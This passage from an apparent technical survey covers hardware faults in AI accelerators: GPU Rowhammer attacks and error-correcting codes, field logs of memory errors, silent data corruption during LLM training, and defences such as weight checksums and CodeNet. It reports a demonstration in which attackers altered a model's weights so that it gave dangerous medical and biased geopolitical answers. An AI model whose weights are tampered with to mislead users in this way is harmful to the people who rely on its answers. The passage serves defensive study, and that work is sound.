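- watch for unusual numbers of memory errors and unexpected resets
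- review which users share a card
- use data-centre products where security matters most

A driver update cannot fully solve the problem because the fault is in the memory hardware. Limiting access to the host's memory does not protect weights stored on the card.

### The assumption that fails

The earlier SECDED calculation assumed, among other things, that errors are rare and independent. The GPUThor counts suggest that the deliberate attack mainly broke the assumption of rarity, because it caused many flips but barely concentrated them in the same words. If the 188,584 flips on the four cards had fallen at random, about 335 words would have contained two of them. The actual number was 387.

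The assumption that errors are rare failed. Over the whole experiment, about 8 in every million bits flipped on the A4000 and 44 in every million on the A5000. The A5000's error rate was about five times as high, and it had about 24 times as many double errors, close to the 27 times expected if double errors grow with the square of the error rate. SECDED performed roughly as it mathematically should at these error rates.

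A small failure probability is also less reassuring when there is an attacker. In the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model, the expected number of words with three errors was only 0.0001, but that assumed nobody was trying to produce one. Someone who can repeat an attack for days needs only one success, so the expected number of failures per day matters less than whether a failure is possible at all in the time the attacker has.

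Error-correcting codes still help. A single flip was enough to ruin a model without them, but with them an attacker needs three flips in the same word to go unnoticed. Four bank-days of attack on the A6000 produced only one such case, alongside 94 detected errors. A crash is disruptive, but the operator can see that something is wrong, and a sudden rise in corrected errors may be a warning before that. Lin and colleagues caution that the card's error records are incomplete.

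Isolation limits the damage from the errors that remain. Both GPUHammer and GPUThor require the attacker to run programs on the victim's card, so a company that runs only its own trusted software there is much less exposed. NVIDIA's server cards from the A100 onwards also have error containment, so a detected error need not stop every program. Containment has no effect on silent errors, because the hardware does not detect them.

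A code that corrected any two wrong bits in a word and detected three would also help. It would have corrected or detected the errors in every word in the GPUThor counts, although a stronger attack might defeat it. The codes in *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* reduce uncorrectable errors by up to 7.87 times compared with SECDED, but they rely on how natural errors cluster. The GPUThor flips were scattered almost at random, so those codes could work less well against them.

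### Changing weights without flipping bits

Because a code preserves whatever values the computer writes, it is no defence against someone who can write to memory in the normal way.

A recent demonstration by the security company Eclypsium seems to have worked like this. CNN's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported on 29 October 2026 that attacks on hardware made chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers. According to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), Eclypsium remotely altered a model's weights on an NVIDIA platform. One altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. The attack took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of it.

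NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks them. This suggests that the attacker wrote new values to memory instead of disturbing the cells, though the news reports do not describe the method. They also do not state how many weights changed or how reliably the altered models gave the intended answers. If the attacker used ordinary writes, the demonstration supports controlling access and checking weights against a trusted copy, but has little bearing on which memory code to choose.

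### Finding and repairing corrupted weights

Software can check weights for changes, whatever the cause, as long as it stores its reference values where an attacker cannot alter them. If it stores two sums for each block of weights instead of a hash, it can also locate a single wrong weight in the block and restore it.

Suppose a block holds the 8-bit weights 3, −1, 4 and 2. The program stores their sum, 8, and a second sum in which it multiplies each weight by its position:

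1×3 + 2×(−1) + 3×4 + 4×2 = 21.

If the sign bit of the third weight flips, 4 becomes −124 in the format that Wang and colleagues used. The sums are now −120 and −363, which are 128 and 384 too low. Dividing 384 by 128 gives 3, so the third weight is wrong, and it is too low by the first difference, 128. Adding 128 restores it to 4. For blocks of 1,024 weights, the two sums take up about 46 bits, less than 0.6% of the storage for the weights.

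Like SECDED, this method can add an error when there are already more than it can handle. If the first and third weights both increase by 1, the differences are 2 and 4, so the program wrongly identifies the second weight as the faulty one and changes it by 2. A hash of the block would show that the repair had failed, and the program could then reload the block from a clean copy. The real-number code of Lu and colleagues can handle many wrong weights at once, but its tests used random errors, and an attacker might find combinations that it decodes wrongly.

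Frequent checks need not take much time. At its full memory speed of 768 gigabytes a second, an A6000 can read a 14-gigabyte model in about 18 milliseconds. Even if the calculations made this ten times slower, a check every minute would use only 0.3% of the card's time. However, the model could give wrong answers for up to a minute before the check found the error. If the attacker can still run programs on the card, restoring the weights is only a temporary repair, and the operator has to remove the attacker or move the model to other memory.

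Training can reduce the harm caused by changes to the weights. Sun and colleagues trained networks to keep their loss low under estimated worst-case weight changes, then tested them with new worst-case changes of a fixed total length.

| Task | Length of the change | Score after ordinary training | Score after resistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | none | 94.3% | 96.1% |
| | 0.2 | 71.4% | 87.9% |
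| | 0.5 | 13.8% | 21.4% |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | none | 35.3 | 35.7 |
| | 1 | 11.2 | 31.3 |
| | 1.5 | 1.6 | 14.9 |

The training improved results on all five tasks even when the weights were intact, whereas the random-noise training of Jacobson and colleagues often reduced accuracy slightly. But it protects against only a limited range of errors. At a length of 0.5, both versions of the CIFAR-10 network were nearly useless. Like random-noise training, this method does not prepare a network for the enormous weights that exponent flips can produce.

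## Errors recorded in working computers

Rowhammer tests measure how many bits an attacker can flip, but most computers never face such an attack. The tests don't measure how often weights change by accident. The best evidence on that comes from memory with error-correcting codes, where the hardware logs the errors it finds. These logs cover all the data in memory, not just a model's weights.

### Server memory

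*DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) analysed the logs of most of Google's servers from January 2006 to June 2008. About a third of the machines and 8% of the memory modules had at least one corrected error a year. The overall rate was 25,000 to 70,000 errors per megabit per billion hours, or roughly 1,800 to 5,000 per gigabyte per year.

Among modules that had any errors, the worst fifth produced more than 94% of these errors. The average over all modules was 3,751 errors a year, but the median for modules with errors was 64. A module that had one error had a more than 85% chance of having another in the same month.

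Schroeder and colleagues concluded that most of the errors came from permanent defects, such as stuck bits, rather than from passing causes such as cosmic rays. The computer can log an error each time it reads a stuck bit, so one bad cell may account for thousands of logged errors.

Errors too large for the error-correcting code to correct affected 1.3% of machines a year. A memory module was 27 to 431 times as likely to have such an error in a month when it had corrected errors.

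### Memory on AI hardware

The memory types in Google's study are now obsolete, but errors in newer memory are just as concentrated. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall*, examined more than 60,000 high-bandwidth memory chips in 19 data centres between March 2021 and June 2023. All 466 million corrected errors in the logs came from 808 chips, about 1.3% of the total, and from 10,817 memory cells, an average of about 43,000 errors per faulty cell. Gu, Gu and colleagues, who studied more than 80,000 such memories used for training large AI models, also found that errors come in bursts and cluster in particular banks.

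For *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected records from three supercomputers with NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs). They counted both the errors and the times a GPU's error count rose.

| | Delta | Polaris | Perlmutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 849 | 2,240 | 7,604 |
| Days of records | 388 | 259 | 326 |
| Single-bit errors | 173,936 | not recorded | 7,010,888 |
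| Single-bit errors per GPU per day | 0.53 | not recorded | 2.83 |
| GPUs with single-bit errors | 43 (5.1%) | not recorded | 344 (4.5%) |
| Double-bit errors | 9 | 39,837 | 17,926 |
| Occasions with double-bit errors | 2 | 44 | 77 |

Delta had 65% of its single-bit errors in one day, and Perlmutter had 20% in one day. Most of the affected GPUs had errors for only a few weeks, so an operator can't prevent errors just by retiring the GPUs that have had the most.

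The earlier SECDED calculation assumed that errors are independent, but these records contradict that assumption. If Perlmutter's single-bit errors had fallen at random across all its GPUs, each with 40 gigabytes of memory, and had stayed uncorrected for a month at a time, the expected number of times two would land in the same 64-bit word over the whole period would be about 0.06. The log contains 77 occasions with double-bit errors, more than a thousand times as many.

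*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) gives an even more extreme example from Delta. In an early version of the paper, which included data from the machine's testing phase, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues traced 99% of nearly 39,000 errors of one serious type to a single GPU.

Double-bit errors are rare on any one GPU. On the three supercomputers, they occurred on 123 occasions in 67.77 million GPU-hours, or an average of once every 63 years per GPU. But *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (2024), a study of the Summit supercomputer, reports that such errors always ended the job. At the three supercomputers' rate, they would stop a job using 16,384 GPUs about every 34 hours.

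Newer GPUs may fail more often because they have more memory. In the later version of the Delta study, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) found an uncorrectable memory error about every 283,000 hours for each A100 GPU and every 89,000 hours for each H100. The A100s had 40 gigabytes of memory and the H100s had 96. Per gigabyte, the time between errors was only about a quarter shorter on the H100s, and that estimate is based on just 24 errors.

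### Expected flips per month for one model

A measured error rate gives a rough estimate for the earlier example of a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, which takes up 14 gigabytes. Assume that the GPU has 40 gigabytes of memory, that errors fall evenly across it, and that each logged error is a different wrong bit. At Perlmutter's rate, the expected number of wrong bits in the weights after 30 days is

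2.83 × 30 × 14/40 ≈ 30.

At Delta's rate, the figure is about 6. Thirty wrong bits among 112 billion is a bit error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, one-millionth of the rate at which Liu and Chen tested OPT-125M. About two of the 30 would still be top exponent bits, where an error can seriously damage a floating-point model.

The weakest assumption is that each logged error is a different wrong bit, since a single bad cell can produce tens of thousands. Counting occasions instead of errors avoids most of this repetition. Perlmutter's log, which has one reading an hour, shows 2,016 occasions with single-bit errors. The estimate then becomes

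2,016/(7,604 × 326) × 30 × 14/40 ≈ 0.009 per month,

or about one a decade. Delta's 3,324 occasions give 0.11 per month, partly because its log has a reading every minute, which splits a long burst into more occasions. The number of faulty cells that Wu and colleagues found gives about 0.012 per month, if each of their memory chips holds eight gigabytes.

The estimates therefore range from about 0.01 to 30 flips a month. The low end is probably closer to the number of distinct wrong bits, but 0.01 is not a firm lower limit because one occasion can include several wrong bits.

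Errors are also unevenly spread, so few copies of the model would have close to the average number. More than 95% of Perlmutter's GPUs had no single-bit errors in the whole period, while the rest averaged about 20,000 each. Most operators would see no bit flips in a given month, but an unlucky one might see thousands of errors from the same few memory cells.

All these figures are for memory with error correction switched off. The hardware corrected the single-bit errors recorded in the logs, so programs on those GPUs received the right values.

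### Processors that calculate wrongly

Error-correcting codes for memory cannot detect when a processor reads the right numbers but calculates the wrong result. If nothing else detects the error, it causes silent data corruption.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) reports that Facebook (now Meta) tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors that silently corrupted data. Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a faulty processor that led to missing rows in a database. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem at Google and puts the rate at a few faulty cores per several thousand machines.

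These figures count defective processors rather than wrong results. Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025), in *Veritas*, give a defect rate of about one processor in 1,000 at large operators, but note that there are no public data on how often these defects make programs go wrong.

Large training runs give a rough idea of how often engineers notice such errors. Meta recorded 419 unexpected component failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3 405B language model on 16,384 H100 GPUs, according to 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*. GPUs or their memory caused half of them. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption, or one every nine days, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini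 models.

Meta's log also shows that error rates carry over poorly from one installation to another. At the rate Cui and colleagues measured for H100s on Delta, Meta's GPUs would have had about 240 uncorrectable memory errors in 54 days, but Meta recorded only about 210 failures from GPUs and memory combined.

### How a wrong calculation becomes a stored weight

A faulty processor can corrupt a model permanently during training, because each training step calculates new weights and writes them to memory. Suppose a weight is 0.5, the correct slope of the loss is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01. Gradient descent should lower the weight by 0.02, to 0.48, but if the processor calculates the slope as 20, the new weight will be 0.3.

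The memory hardware then computes check bits for 0.3 and protects that value just as it would have protected 0.48. The saved model file also contains 0.3, and a hash of the file can only confirm that the file has not changed since it was saved. No backup contains 0.48, because no computer calculated it. To repair the model, engineers have to restore a copy from before the error and repeat the training since then.

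Later training can sometimes undo the damage. In the ridge regression example with a curvature of 110, a learning rate of 0.001 multiplies the distance from the best weight by 0.89 at each step, so only 0.3% of an error remains after 50 steps. In a neural network, the same error may send training towards a different minimum. In either case, an error in the last few steps leaves little time for recovery.

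### Training on faulty machines

Ma and colleagues measured these effects on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent data corruption. They trained identical models at the same time on a faulty machine and a healthy one. Their software made all healthy machines produce exactly the same results, so any difference had to come from the fault.

Error rates varied widely between machines. In one type of calculation, the worst machine got an average of 2.9% of results wrong, while three machines made no errors in this part of the study. Errors often came in bursts, with long error-free periods between them. To measure the effect on a single training step, Ma and colleagues copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every step. The error in the gradient was never larger than 5.1% of the gradient.

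Ma and colleagues then let the errors accumulate while training language models from scratch. The loss looked identical on the faulty machines and the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily apart. On one machine, the weights matched exactly for about 450 steps and then began to diverge quickly. The weights diverged at similar rates on most machines, although some machines made errors far more often than others. They infer that an error only needs to push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then determines how fast the paths separate.

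Hardware errors that change a model's weights do not necessarily make it less accurate. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six question-answering tasks. On one, CosmosQA, the model trained on the healthy machine scored 90.8%, and most of those trained on faulty machines scored within about a point of that. Shuffling the training examples differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7% of the model's answers, more than the hardware errors usually did.

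One faulty machine, however, produced a model with an accuracy of zero on CosmosQA. The model's loss had jumped near the end of training. The loss made similar jumps earlier in training on two other machines, and those models recovered.

These tests probably exaggerate the effect of one faulty machine on a large training run, because the faulty machine did all the calculations for its model. In a run on thousands of GPUs, one machine would do only a small share.

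### Coding the calculation itself

*CodeNet* was an early attempt to correct errors in training calculations. Like the real-number code of Lu and colleagues, it ties the weights of different neurons together so that an error shows up when their outputs don't add up. For example, if two neurons have weights (2, −1) and (1, 3), and a third unit stores their sum, (3, 2), the third unit's output should equal the sum of the other two. In *CodeNet*, this check also has to remain valid as the weights change.

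A training step adds a multiple of the input to each neuron's weights. If the input is (1, 1), and the step adds 0.1 times the input to the first neuron's weights and subtracts 0.2 times the input from the second's, it must subtract 0.1 times the input from those of the third unit, which holds their sum. The weights become (2.1, −0.9), (0.8, 2.8) and (2.9, 1.9), and the last pair is still the sum of the other two. The computer therefore doesn't have to add up all the weights again after each step, which would take about as much work as the calculation it is checking.

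Activation functions do not preserve the sum. Outputs of 1 and −4 add up to −3. A ReLU turns the outputs into 1 and 0, which add up to 1, but it turns −3 into 0. *CodeNet* therefore encodes each layer separately and checks the results before the activation. With more check units, it can correct errors as well as detect them.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, each processing node had a 0.03% chance of an error in each main calculation. *CodeNet* finished 2,000 training steps on 38 nodes in 39 minutes and reached 89% accuracy. Doing every calculation twice, on 40 nodes, gave the same accuracy but took almost four hours. When the two results differed, there was no way to tell which was right, so training had to go back to the last saved state. Without protection, accuracy was very poor.

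The experimenters added these errors artificially, and designed *CodeNet* for large errors. Errors on real machines can be much smaller. Ma and colleagues tried checksums for matrix multiplication on their faulty machines, but the checksums did not detect errors reliably. They suggest repeating part of the calculation on another machine and comparing the results.

Repeating every computation would double the work. The method in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) instead checks for suspicious weight updates and repeats only the latest training step when it finds one. This limited the damage from injected faults in language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

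In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the location of an error matters most while the model is calculating its predictions. Errors in the calculations that determine how strongly tokens influence one another had lasting effects, so their method always repeats those calculations and uses safeguards that require less computation elsewhere. The method kept training close to normal under injected faults and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

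### What the records miss

Operators decide what to record and publish. Single-bit errors were not recorded on Polaris, and several months of data from Perlmutter were lost. Cui and colleagues had no record of isolated single-bit errors on Delta.

Silent errors are even harder to count. Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Silent Data Corruptions in the Wild*, explain that these errors leave no trace in system logs and can cause problems in systems far from the faulty machine. Memory logs can also be wrong, because the hardware may record a successful correction when SECDED treats a three-bit error as a single-bit error.

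Hardware damage to a model can also be hard to recognize. If the errors change no more answers than a different shuffle of the training examples would, nobody has a reason to suspect the hardware. If a model does badly after training, the cause could equally be poor data or a badly chosen learning rate.

None of these field studies documents a deployed model that failed because accidental errors had corrupted its weights. The closest case is the model with zero accuracy on CosmosQA, which came from an experiment on a machine already known to be faulty. This is only weak evidence that no such failure has occurred, because the studies examined hardware logs and training runs, not the answers of models in use. Restarting a malfunctioning model from a clean file may also erase the only evidence of a flipped bit.
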